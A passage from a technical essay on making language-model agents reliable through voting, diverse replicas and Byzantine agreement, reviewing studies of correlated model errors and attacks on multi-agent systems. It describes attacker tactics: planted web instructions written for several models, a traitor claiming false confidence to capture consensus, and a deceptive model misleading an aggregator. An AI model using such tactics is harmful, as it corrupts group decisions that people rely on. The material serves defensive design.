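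Popov and Strigini, in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, call this argument tentative and note that it relies on the gain in Knight and Leveson's experiment. That gain may not carry over to better or worse programs. Littlewood and colleagues compared the NASA group's results under six simulated conditions. Voting reduced failures 64-fold where single versions failed on 0.64% of inputs, but only about twofold where they failed on 0.004%. Knight and Leveson's data show roughly the opposite trend, so a designer cannot tell in advance which trend will apply. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the 15 least reliable programs from those data, the gain rose from 19-fold to 92-fold, although few failures remained to measure it.

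In 2001, Lui Sha asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on one reliable implementation or on three that vote. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, a 2009 essay, reports that his answer was almost always the single implementation. Language models weaken the budget argument by making code cheaper to produce, but they do not make the versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment, and the versions again failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

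### A ceiling on the benefit

Reliability engineers often describe shared causes with a single number, *β*. Suppose each replica fails with probability *p*. A share *β* of its failures comes from a common cause that makes all the replicas fail at once, and the rest occur independently. For small *p*, a two-out-of-three vote then fails with probability of about

*βp* + 3(1 − *β*)²*p*².

The first term stays the same however many replicas vote, so voting can reduce failures by a factor of at most about 1/*β*. With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, three replicas reduce the failure rate from 1% to 0.12%. An orchestrator that adds two more calls reduces it only to 0.10%, which is almost the limit.

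Knight and Leveson's 19-fold gain corresponds to a *β* of about 5%, and the example with 1% hard inputs corresponds to a *β* of about 50%. The model is cruder than Eckhardt and Lee's because it assumes that a shared cause makes every replica fail. If a difficult input makes only a third of versions fail, a vote among more versions can still produce the right answer.

A *β* measured on ordinary inputs also does not apply when an attacker keeps using one input that defeats every replica, because *β* is then effectively 1.

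### Variants that no single attack can fit

A designer can build a particular difference into the versions instead of hoping they will differ in useful ways. Cox, Evans and colleagues, including John Knight of the 1986 experiment, did this in *N-Variant Systems* (2006). They automatically generated two variants of the same program, ran both on the same inputs, and used a monitor to compare their behaviour.

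In one design, every valid memory address starts with a 0 in the first variant and with a 1 in the second. Many attacks overwrite a stored address so that the program jumps where the attacker chooses. Any complete address the attacker supplies starts with either 0 or 1, so it is invalid in one variant. That variant crashes, and the monitor stops the system. A second design tags each variant's machine instructions differently, so code that the attacker injects cannot carry the right tag for both.

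The protection works even if the attacker knows the design, since that knowledge does not help them find an address that works in both variants. It also does not depend on how often programmers make the same mistakes. But it covers only the kind of attack the variants were built for. Both variants contain the same billing logic, so an arithmetic mistake in it produces the same wrong bill in both. An attacker can also still shut down the service by triggering the alarm.

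The N-variant idea is hard to transfer to prompts. If the orchestrator gave the installation tool a different random name in each replica's prompt, a planted tool call with a fixed name would work in at most one replica. But the plain sentence "install this package" could still work in all of them, because each model would look up the right name itself. A hostile router could also get around the random names, because it sees each replica's prompt and can write a different reply to each. RobustRAG, which gives each replica one document, is closer to an N-variant system, because a single planted page can reach only one replica, whatever its wording.

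## Measuring whether language models make the same mistakes

Before three models vote on call 18, the designer can run them on a set of cases with known solutions and count how often they pick a wrong package together.

### A test for a proposed set of models

1. Collect cases like those the agent will face, and give every model the same ones. For call 18, these could be 1,000 past tasks for which an experienced developer has chosen the right package.
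2. Record which cases each model gets wrong, and which wrong answer it gives.
3. Count the cases on which the planned vote would fail, and calculate how many there would be if the models failed independently.
4. Work out what share of the possible gain the vote achieves.
5. Compare the vote with the best single model.
6. Repeat the test whenever a provider updates one of the models.

The share in step 4 comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. It is

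share = (*V* − *S*) / (*I* − *S*),

where *S* is the average success rate of the single models, *V* is the measured success rate of the vote, and *I* is the success rate the vote would have if failures were independent.

Suppose models A, B and C fail on 40, 50 and 60 of the 1,000 cases. If they failed independently, A and B would both fail on 40 × 50 / 1,000 = 2 cases, and at least two of the three would fail on about 7. Suppose at least two actually fail on 25. Then *S* is 0.950, *V* is 0.975 and *I* is 0.993, so the vote achieves 58% of the possible gain. It fails on 15 fewer cases than model A alone. This calculation assumes the worst case, in which the vote fails whenever at least two models fail. The answers recorded in step 2 show how many of these 25 cases had models naming the same wrong package.

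Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a larger set fails together, so checking only pairs can mislead. For example, suppose each of three models fails on 200 of 400 questions, and each pair fails together on 100. If all three fail on the same 100 questions, a majority vote fails only on those. If each pair shares a different 100 failures, all three never fail on the same question, but the vote fails on 300. Because the pairwise counts are the same in both cases, the designer has to count how often the vote itself fails.

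Chen also points out that choosing one of the models' answers by vote cannot give a right answer when all of them are wrong. If all the models fail on the same 5% of cases and the best model fails on 7%, voting can beat the best model by at most two percentage points.

Joint failures are rare, so small tests measure their rate only roughly. Chen ran 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17. That is a joint failure rate of 5.2%, with a range of 3.0% to 8.1% from sampling error alone. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%.

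An error in the answer key looks like a mistake that all the models share, so the cases that every model fails are worth rechecking. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 15 models tested missed five questions, at least one of which referred to a document the models had not received. Another question that nearly all the models missed had an answer option reading "thirty percent (10%)". Grading software can also be wrong. Chen's first grading program was off by 26 percentage points on one model's accuracy.

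*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends a similar comparison of observed and expected joint failures, calculated separately for each type of fault. Two models may fail independently on memory errors but together on mistakes about who may access what. Ghanem also advises keeping the test cases secret and changing them periodically, because an attacker who knows them can prepare for them.

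### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's missile specification to five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, which ran 23 models between them. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

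Twenty-seven versions never failed. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. This ratio of 3.7 is lower than the tenfold excess of 1986 because one very poor version accounts for most of the expected joint failures. Without that version, the published counts imply about 31 expected joint failures, while the actual number stays at 429.

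Nearly all the joint failures came from one geometry error. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program must find the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead used the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, this circle is larger than necessary, and the program may report that the points do not fit when they do. The counts imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs for this reason. These versions came from several agents and included all three languages.

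Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. However, one poor version, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounted for more than half of the single-version failures, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. Without that version, the mean would fall only from about 173 to about 123.

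At the 95th percentile, voting made almost no difference, with 429 failures for a single version and 419 for a group of three. A group fails on the 419 inputs whenever two of its members share the geometry error, and 31% of the groups contain at least two such versions. Voting did protect against the worst case, since no group failed on more than 419 inputs. But a designer who had run this test could do much better by choosing versions that don't share the error, or could just use Codex, since all 11 of its admitted programs ran without a failure.

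The average failure rate was lower than in 1986, but this does not show that the models program better than people. *Reliability via N-version programming* points out that human programmers in later experiments also had much lower error rates than Knight and Leveson's students. It also mentions the untested possibility that versions share mistakes because they all follow the same specification. Some of the smaller groups of failures support this. The specification did not say how to measure an angle, and two formulas that are equal in exact arithmetic gave different results after rounding. The circle error looks more like a plain mathematical mistake.

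A week earlier, safety engineers had raised doubts about the approach while discussing *Jas* (Hickey, 2026), a case study that used AI to build a drawing program in five versions. In the mailing-list thread *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (2026), Martyn Thomas warned that different language models may share weaknesses, just as similarly taught people do. He wanted more research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety applications that need high dependability. Steve Tockey (2026) added that models trained on existing code should be expected to repeat its common defects, and that correctness depends on the specification regardless.

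Derek Jones (2026) replied that models trained mainly on text from different cultures, such as Chinese and American, might differ more than programmers do. He also expected different programming languages to help. The experiment by Ron and colleagues supports Thomas and Tockey on shared errors and gives little support to Jones's expectation about programming languages. It did not isolate the effect of culture.

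### Twelve models on 224 programming problems

One specification with one dominant error is a narrow basis for general conclusions. Nogueira and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 contest-style problems, in five programming languages and with three prompt styles. They left out very easy and very hard problems, discarded programs that failed three basic tests, and simulated votes among the remaining programs. A program or a vote counted as successful on a problem only if it passed every test.

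The average success rate rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Three programs achieved 43% of the gain that would be possible if the programs failed independently, and five achieved 44%. The table breaks down the share for three programs by whether they had the same model, language or prompt style.

| What the designer varies | Share of the gain if it is the same | Share if it differs |
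|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt style | 0.41 | 0.44 |

With five programs from one model, voting achieved only 0.24 of the possible gain. Some pairs of models did better than average. Votes among five programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.69. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which succeeded 98% of the time on its own. Votes that mixed its programs with GPT-4.1-mini's succeeded 97% of the time.

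The researchers also calculated an overlap score for each pair of programs, based on which tests both failed. A score of zero means the two programs fail independently, and with ten ordinary tests per problem the score cannot exceed 3. The average was 2.04. It rose to 3.39 on tests of extreme or unusual inputs, partly because there were about twice as many of these tests, which raises the maximum to about 4.4. Even allowing for this, programs seem to fail together somewhat more on unusual inputs.

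Programs that fail on different tests may still contain the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of them used only totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Programs that share a flaw like this can look diverse on one set of tests and fail together on another.

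These figures may not hold for the strongest models, because the study left out the largest ones. The problems also have precise specifications and one correct behaviour, unlike ordinary software. Nogueira and colleagues consider this a best case for independent errors, since real projects add ambiguities that every model can misread.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

A vote suffers most when the models agree on a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in two collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In the second, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

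Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company, shared a basic architecture, or were more accurate. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A designer who used both for diversity would in effect be counting one model's answer twice.

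Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Simple agreement rates would exaggerate this, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

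For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% by chance. If they agree on 80%, *κ* is about 0.42. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They found that *κ* rose with accuracy, and that harder questions explained little of the increase.

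Nogueira and colleagues report the opposite for programs, where the stronger models had more distinctive failures. Both results can be true. Weaker models often make simple programming errors that stronger models avoid, such as using a method that is too slow for large inputs. In a multiple-choice test, the wrong options are fixed in advance, so even strong models can choose the same plausible wrong answer. It is therefore risky to use a set of models' results on one kind of task to predict how they will behave on another.

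On the Colombian law test, a majority vote among 15 models lost many correct answers that individual models had given. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the 305 multiple-choice questions, but the vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues attribute the poor result to these shared errors, but the weak models must also have contributed, since the average model scored only about 75%. A vote among the four best models would have been a fairer test of whether voting helps.

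For numerical estimates, a formula gives the number of independent replies that *N* correlated ones are worth:

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies it to votes on competition mathematics, where it is only approximate. At *ρ* = 0.3, eight replies count as 2.6, and no number of replies can count as more than 3.3.

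*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured much higher correlations when 15 small models estimated unknown quantities. After reducing the influence of extreme values, the correlation between two models' average errors was about 0.65, so 15 models would be equivalent to only about one and a half independent ones. Repeated replies from one model to the same question varied almost independently around that model's average. Averaging more replies therefore reduces the random variation, but every model's average can still be wrong in the same direction.

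### Attacks that work on several models

All these experiments measure mistakes that models make when nobody is trying to mislead them. An attacker looks for text that misleads most of the voting models, and may find some even if the models' ordinary mistakes rarely coincide.

There is some evidence that attacks on one model also work on others. According to Ghanem, inputs designed to fool one machine-learning model also fool others to the extent that the models share structure, and poisoned training data can affect every model trained on it. The evidence on transfer comes mostly from older kinds of models, such as image classifiers. For language-model agents, the attacks by Xu and colleagues succeeded against most of the models that wrote their own security rules, but there seems to be little published evidence on how often the same text works on several models.

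Low error correlation on ordinary cases is weak evidence that a group of models will resist an attack. First, the test cases are a sample of normal work, and the attacker's text may be unlike anything in the sample. Second, a planted instruction may exploit an ability that all the models need, such as following a clearly written request, rather than a shared mistake. Third, no single instruction has to work on every model, because one web page can contain three instructions, each written for a different model.

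The attacker can also keep trying. Suppose each planted text has an independent 5% chance of persuading each of three models. A text then wins a two-out-of-three vote only 0.7% of the time, but an attacker who tries 100 texts has about a 52% chance of winning at least once.

The designer therefore needs a separate test for attacks. The test should give every model in the set the same planted texts and record how often the attacker's intended answer wins the vote. The person writing the texts should know which models are voting and be free to revise each text after a failure. Measuring the success rate against each model separately is a poor substitute, because it doesn't show whether the same texts succeed against several models.

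### What to vary first, and when to use one strong model

It is best to first vary the model's lineage, meaning the base model and training data it descends from. In the programming tests, using different models helped more than changing the language or the prompt. The company name is only a rough guide to lineage, because companies train on overlapping data and sometimes build on the same base model. Chen found that models from the same family had somewhat more correlated errors (0.53 compared with 0.46 on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 compared with 0.38 on a harder set). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that family made no clear difference among the small models it tested. In the Colombian test, models of similar strength grouped together, and Claude Opus was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet.

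Closely related models should not each get a full vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, proposes voting within each family first and then between families. This stops one large family from outvoting the others, but it makes no difference if all the families are the same size, and it can make the results worse if one family is usually wrong.

Varying the method comes next, although the evidence for it is more theoretical. For call 18, one replica could choose a package by reading the documentation while another compares how the candidates behave on sample files. The replicas have to do different work. When Nogueira and colleagues only asked for unconventional solutions, the failures overlapped about as much as before. *Model Capability Dominates* also found that giving voters different reasoning strategies in their prompts did not help. Ghanem suggests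 using ordinary analysis programs for part of the work, since they do not share a language model's training, but each program covers only the faults its developers had in mind.

The programming language is worth varying if it costs little, and the prompt matters least. Neither is a substitute for a different model.

Using one strong model is better than combining several if it is clearly more accurate than the others, or if its error rate is already close to the rate at which they all fail together. Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats the best one unless something in the question shows which model to trust. When Chen asked a language model to pick the best model for each question, it found no such signal and picked the same one every time. Voting is more promising when several models are about equally good and fail on different questions. Chen found that a diverse set then did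 better than repeated calls to one model.

An orchestrator can also use a second model to decide when to stop and ask a person. Suppose the strongest model would choose a wrong package in 20 of 1,000 runs and a second model in 40. Both are wrong in 10 runs, and in 9 of those they choose the same wrong package. If the orchestrator installs a package only when both models agree, wrong installations fall from 20 to 9, but it stops to ask a person in 41 runs. This is probably worthwhile for call 18, where it adds only one model call to a run of 40. For calls that only read files, the strongest model alone is enough.

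## When copies must agree among themselves

In the votes described so far, one orchestrator receives and counts every reply. When several companies each run their own agent, there may be no program they all trust to count the votes. The agents must then agree on a decision by exchanging messages, and a dishonest agent can send conflicting messages to the others.

Suppose a shop, a warehouse and a bank exchange invoices, and each runs its own agent. The shop's agent announces whether all three will switch to a new invoice format tonight or wait. Either choice works if everyone makes it, but if only some switch, the invoices no longer match and payments fail. Lamport and colleagues describe the same situation as a commanding general sending an order to lieutenants, and set two conditions:

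- All honest lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is honest, they obey the order he sent.

### One traitor among three

Suppose the warehouse receives "switch" from the shop, but the bank reports that the shop told it to wait. If the shop is honest and the bank is lying, the second condition requires the warehouse to switch. If the bank is honest and the shop sent two different orders, the warehouse receives the same messages, so it has to switch in that case too. But in that case the bank has received "wait" from the shop and heard "switch" from the warehouse, so by the same reasoning it has to wait. The two honest parties then act differently, which breaks the first condition.

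Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, and refer them to the rigorous proof in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport. In a later note on that paper, Lamport recalls that people had generally assumed a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor. A former Boeing employee told him that the company's passenger-plane designers had known of the problem since 1986, but that its military and space-station teams still did not understand it in the early 1990s.

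Adding parties helps only if fewer than a third of them are traitors. Suppose six agents could survive two traitors. The shop, the warehouse and the bank could then run two agents each, and the group would survive if one company were dishonest. Three companies could therefore survive one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument works for any group of 3*f* agents with *f* traitors. A designer should also count the operators as well as the agents. Seven agents can survive two traitors, but if one company runs three of them, a single break-in there can create three traitors.

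Lamport and colleagues show that more than two-thirds of the group must be honest even if the parties only have to agree approximately, such as by acting within ten minutes of each other.

### Four parties

With a fourth party, say a delivery firm, the group can tolerate one traitor. The shop sends its order to the other three. Each of them tells the other two what it received, then follows the majority of the three values it holds. If the warehouse lies, the bank and the delivery firm still each hold two true values out of three. If the shop lies, the other three are honest, so they hold the same three values and reach the same majority. A party treats a missing message as "wait", so the group fails closed.

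To tolerate more than one traitor, the parties must also relay what others relayed to them. With *f* traitors this takes *f* + 1 rounds, and in the last round *n* parties send up to (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − *f* − 1) messages. Four parties with one traitor send up to 6, and seven parties with two traitors send up to 120. These short messages between ordinary programs should cost little compared with the model calls.

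### What signatures change

If the parties sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, three parties can tolerate one traitor. Suppose the shop signs "switch" for the warehouse and "wait" for the bank. Each passes on the signed order it received, so both see that the shop signed conflicting orders. They then know the shop is dishonest and fall back on "wait". If the bank is the traitor, it cannot invent an order from an honest shop. Each message also needs a serial number, or a traitor could reuse a signed "switch" from last week. The parties can set this up without a model provider's help, because each signs its own messages.

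With signatures, the honest parties can agree on what the shop ordered no matter how many traitors there are. But when each party has its own opinion and the group follows the majority, honest opinions must outnumber dishonest ones, which takes 2*f* + 1 parties if *f* of them are dishonest. Lamport's note gives the same number for agreement with signatures.

These results assume that every message arrives within a known time, so a missing message indicates a fault. On an ordinary network, a silent party may be honest but slow, and the requirement rises to 3*f* + 1 parties even with signatures. The course notes *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerence (Castro and Liskov)* explain why. A group of *n* must be able to continue with *n* − *f* replies, because *f* traitors may never answer. If the missing parties are honest, though, *f* of the replies received may be bad. The remaining *n* − 2*f* good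 replies must outnumber the *f* bad ones, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

Schneider notes that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if messages can take arbitrarily long. Agents that wait for model calls therefore need generous time limits, because an honest party's reply may take seconds or minutes.

### When a voter is enough

The table shows how many copies it takes to tolerate *f* bad ones, assuming every good copy gives the right answer. That assumption often fails because models share mistakes.

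| Copies | For one bad copy | What they make possible | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* + 1 | 2 | Detecting a mismatch and stopping, since at least one copy is good | A trusted program compares the replies |
| 2*f* + 1 | 3 | Outvoting the bad copies | A trusted voter receives every reply directly |
| 2*f* + 1 | 3 | Agreeing on a majority without a trusted voter | Signatures, and messages that arrive within a known time |
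| 3*f* + 1 | 4 | Agreeing on a majority without a trusted voter | No signatures needed if messages arrive within a known time; also possible with late messages |

The example agent needs only a voter. Its orchestrator sends each replica a prompt and receives the reply directly. The replicas don't communicate with one another, so a bad one can't send conflicting messages to the others. An agreement protocol would add messages without improving the vote, and if the replicas read each other's replies, a bad replica could cause errors in the others.

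*The Six Sigma Agent* also uses 2*f* + 1 replicas, because it treats wrong answers as crash faults. That number is right for any orchestrator that counts the votes itself, even if the bad replies are malicious.

If the designer doesn't trust the orchestrator's machine, the server that holds the main branch can be the trusted voter instead. It could accept a change only if two of three orchestrators on separate machines approve it.

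Several parties need the protocol when they must act on the same decision and none will let another's machine do the counting. Even then, the shop, the warehouse and the bank could appoint a neutral service to count, which is simpler if they can find one they all trust.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

An agreement protocol ensures that the honest parties use the same value, but that value may be wrong. Lamport and colleagues make this point about faulty input devices, which may supply meaningless readings, and recommend using several devices for important inputs. If the new invoice format has a flaw that every party's model overlooked, the protocol will make all of them switch to the flawed format.

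"The Byzantine Generals Problem" argues that a few traitors can swing a majority only when the honest generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. That is reasonable for generals choosing between attack and retreat, but not for language models, which may divide evenly between a right answer and a wrong one because the question is hard.

### Model calls inside replicated programs

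Many fault-tolerant services run several copies of the same program, a method Schneider calls the state machine approach. The copies start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order, so all the correct copies produce identical output and a voter can pick out a faulty one. This requires a deterministic program, one whose output depends only on the requests it has processed.

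An orchestrator that calls a language model is not deterministic, because the model's replies vary. Suppose three copies of the example agent's orchestrator each make their own calls. One may start by reading the billing code and another by running the tests. Their prompts then differ, so their later replies diverge, and by call 18 they may be evaluating different kinds of package. A voter would receive three different outputs although none of the copies was faulty.

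Chu concludes that classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents, because the agents' behaviour is neither deterministic nor verifiable. The objection holds for putting the model inside each replicated program, but not for agreement protocols in general. Schneider's tutorial describes a similar problem in a program that reads a changing sensor. He solves it by moving the sensor reads into a separate client, which sends each value to the replicated program as a request.

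A designer can treat a model call like the sensor. One party makes the call, an agreement protocol delivers the reply to every copy, and all the copies process the same text. If nobody should have to rely on one party's call, each party makes its own, the protocol distributes all the replies, and a fixed rule in ordinary code chooses among them. The replies may differ, as the generals' observations of the enemy may.

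Chu also points out that the classical model assumes a fixed, known number of traitors, whereas a compromised agent may infect its peers through its messages. Restricting what the agents can send can reduce this risk. If the warehouse's program accepts only a signed "switch" or "wait", the shop cannot slip an instruction into the prompt of the warehouse's model.

### Models that negotiate an agreement

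Some researchers have let models negotiate with each other instead of having code collect their answers. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random whole number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to agree on any one of these numbers. In every round, each agent announced a number with a short justification, saw what the others had announced, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

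In 600 runs without any malicious agents, the group reached a valid agreement only 41.6% of the time. Most of the failures were stalls, in which the agents ran out of rounds, rather than agreements on a bad number. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Warning the agents that some of them might be malicious, though none were, also made stalls more likely. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it.

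Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four traitors to a group of eight honest agents. Even one traitor made the success rate collapse, again mostly because the agents stalled. These traitors had to send everyone the same message, whereas the generals' problem is hard because traitors can send conflicting ones.

Without traitors, ordinary code could solve this task in one exchange by having every agent adopt the lowest number announced in the first round. Stronger models may do better than the small ones used in the experiment, but a designer has little reason to rely on a model for a step that a fixed rule can complete every time.

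In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) added a rule of this kind to a similar game. Their game had a varying number *B* of traitors and 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, another small model. Before each honest agent chose its next number, code sorted the proposals it had received, discarded the *B* lowest and the *B* highest, and passed only the rest to the model.

Over 30 trials for each number of traitors, the filter raised the rate of agreement to about 100%. Smaller tests with two traitors varied how random the model's replies were, with ten trials at each setting. Without the filter, the agents agreed in 80%, 10% or 0% of trials, depending on the setting. With it, they agreed in every trial. Giving unfiltered agents 30 rounds instead of 10 did not help against six or nine traitors. The filter also worked when the designer overestimated the number of traitors.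 When it was set to discard the six highest and six lowest numbers, the agents agreed in every trial with four, two or no traitors.

However, the attack was of a kind that the filter was well suited to stop, because the traitors pushed their numbers towards 0 or 50 without knowing that the honest agents were discarding extremes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the honest range could evade the filter. For example, if the honest agents are divided between 24 and 25, a traitor who proposes 24 looks like one of them and may help keep them divided.

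The classical theory guarantees approximate agreement only if a fixed formula calculates the next number from the filtered values. Here a model chose that number, so the guarantee does not apply. The filter also needs values it can sort from lowest to highest. Package names and program fixes have no such order, so the example agent could not use the filter for call 18.

### Weighting votes by confidence

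Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that their method can tolerate six bad agents out of seven, far above the classical limit of fewer than a third. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

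The six bad agents were weaker models answering as well as they could. In one version, the good agent ran GPT-4o-mini and the others ran GPT-3.5-turbo. Each test used ten questions, which the researchers chose because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one wrong.

Many of the "bad" agents' answers were right. If the good agent alone had been right, average accuracy before the agents communicated would have been at most 14%. In the mathematics test where every agent could communicate with every other, that average was 70%, so the six bad agents were right at least 65% of the time. The method raised the average to 90%. On safety questions, where the bad agents did worse, the group's final answer was right only 30% of the time.

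A second version replaced the reported confidence with a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to estimate whether the answer is right. This version chose the right answer to all ten questions in both tests. But whoever runs a model controls those numbers, so a stranger running one could falsify them as easily as a stated confidence.

None of this contradicts the classical bound, which concerns the worst case. Without signatures, every protocol has some behaviour by a third or more of the parties that defeats it, and an experiment in which the bad agents behave differently cannot refute this. Anand and Pappas make the same point about their own filter, which kept working beyond the limit because their traitors did not use the strongest attack.

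The rule used by Zheng and colleagues may fail if even one agent lies about its confidence. Suppose six honest agents support the right answer with a confidence of 0.95, and one attacker claims 1.0 for a wrong answer. All six adopt the attacker's answer because its claimed confidence is higher.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on groups of four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one attacker that sent a weaker model's answers with a claimed confidence of 1.0. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, Zheng's method reduced the agents' average accuracy from 69.0% to 14.3%. On competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 61.9% to zero.

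Their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what the sender claims. Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer. In every round it then does the following:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It has its own model score each answer it receives.
3. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It has its model write a revised answer using the rest.

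*F* is the largest number of bad neighbours the designer expects an agent to have. On the same commonsense questions, average accuracy was 69.5% both before and after the exchange.

In a group of *n* agents that runs for *T* rounds, each agent makes one model call for its first answer and two in each round, for a total of *n*(1 + 2*T*) calls. Seven agents running for six rounds make 91 calls, more than twice as many as the example agent makes in its whole run. A plain vote among the seven would take seven calls.

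In the test with the strongest model, a plain vote would even have been more accurate than either method. Lee and colleagues tested four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol alongside three attackers on mathematics competition problems. Working alone, the four agents answered every problem correctly, so a majority vote on the seven first answers would have been right every time. After six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, the majority was right on 93% of the problems, compared with 10% under Zheng's method.

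Self-Anchored Consensus depends on how well each agent's model scores answers. An overconfident agent may discard good answers and keep its own wrong one. In the commonsense test, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 83% to 67% after the first round before recovering, so the result also depends on when the exchange stops. Lee and colleagues tested groups of only seven or nine agents, without tools, against one kind of attacker. A real attacker would probably write its answers to persuade the models that score them, but this one did not.

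### Combining several judges' scores

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer and evaluator agents judge. Many agreement protocols have one leader propose an answer for the others to accept or reject. If several leaders in a row are dishonest, the group loses a round each time. It may also accept a mediocre proposal when a better answer is available. In DecentLLMs, all the workers answer at once, and the evaluators score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria.

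For each answer, code then combines the evaluators' lists of five scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the lists. A few extreme scores move this median much less than they would move an average. The system also sends answers and scores through a broadcast protocol that stops a dishonest agent from showing different versions to different evaluators. Ordinary code therefore handles the part of the task that the Byzantine generals problem describes.

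On 100 difficult exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 64% and 50% for two leader-based votes. The comparison is weak because Jo and Park did not run the leader-based systems on these questions, but assumed that the leader would propose an answer ranked about a third or halfway down the list. Some of the evaluators were much stronger models than the workers, so it might have been simpler to have the evaluators answer the questions.

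In one example with eight honest evaluators, Jo and Park added dishonest ones that gave full marks to a bad worker and zero to everyone else. The system still chose a good answer with six dishonest evaluators but failed with seven, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. Jo and Park warn that the median score is easier to manipulate when honest evaluators' scores differ widely. In this example, one honest evaluator gave a correct answer 19 out of 100 and another gave it 100. The bad worker's answers contained inserted advertisements and altered numbers, which made them easier to mark down than plausible wrong answers would be.

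### One deceptive model among seven

In some systems, models build on one another's work without having to agree. In a mixture of agents, several models answer a question, a second group reads those answers and writes improved ones, and a final model combines them into one reply. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested a mixture of seven models arranged in groups of three, three and one, with one deceptive model in the second group.

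A judge model compared replies to general questions with those of an older version of GPT-4. Llama-3.1-70B won 38.1% of these comparisons on its own and 49.2% as the final model in the mixture. With one deceptive model, the mixture won 37.9%, so the six extra models no longer helped.

In a reading test, the final model had to answer questions about a passage it could not see, using arguments from six helper models. The honest helpers also had the right answer, while the deceptive one argued for a wrong answer and against the right one. When each helper had a different part of the passage, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%, close to the 37.9% that the final model scored without help. When all six helpers saw the whole passage, accuracy fell much less, from 97.4% to 87.8% with Llama-3.1-70B as the final model.

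One bad model in seven would not change the result of a majority vote if the other six were right, because a vote counts each reply once, however persuasive it is. Here the final model read arguments instead of counting answers, and in a mixture like this, one persuasive bad reply can outweigh several honest ones. In the reading test, the two honest models in the second group had the right answer, so a majority vote among that group's three answers would have been correct.

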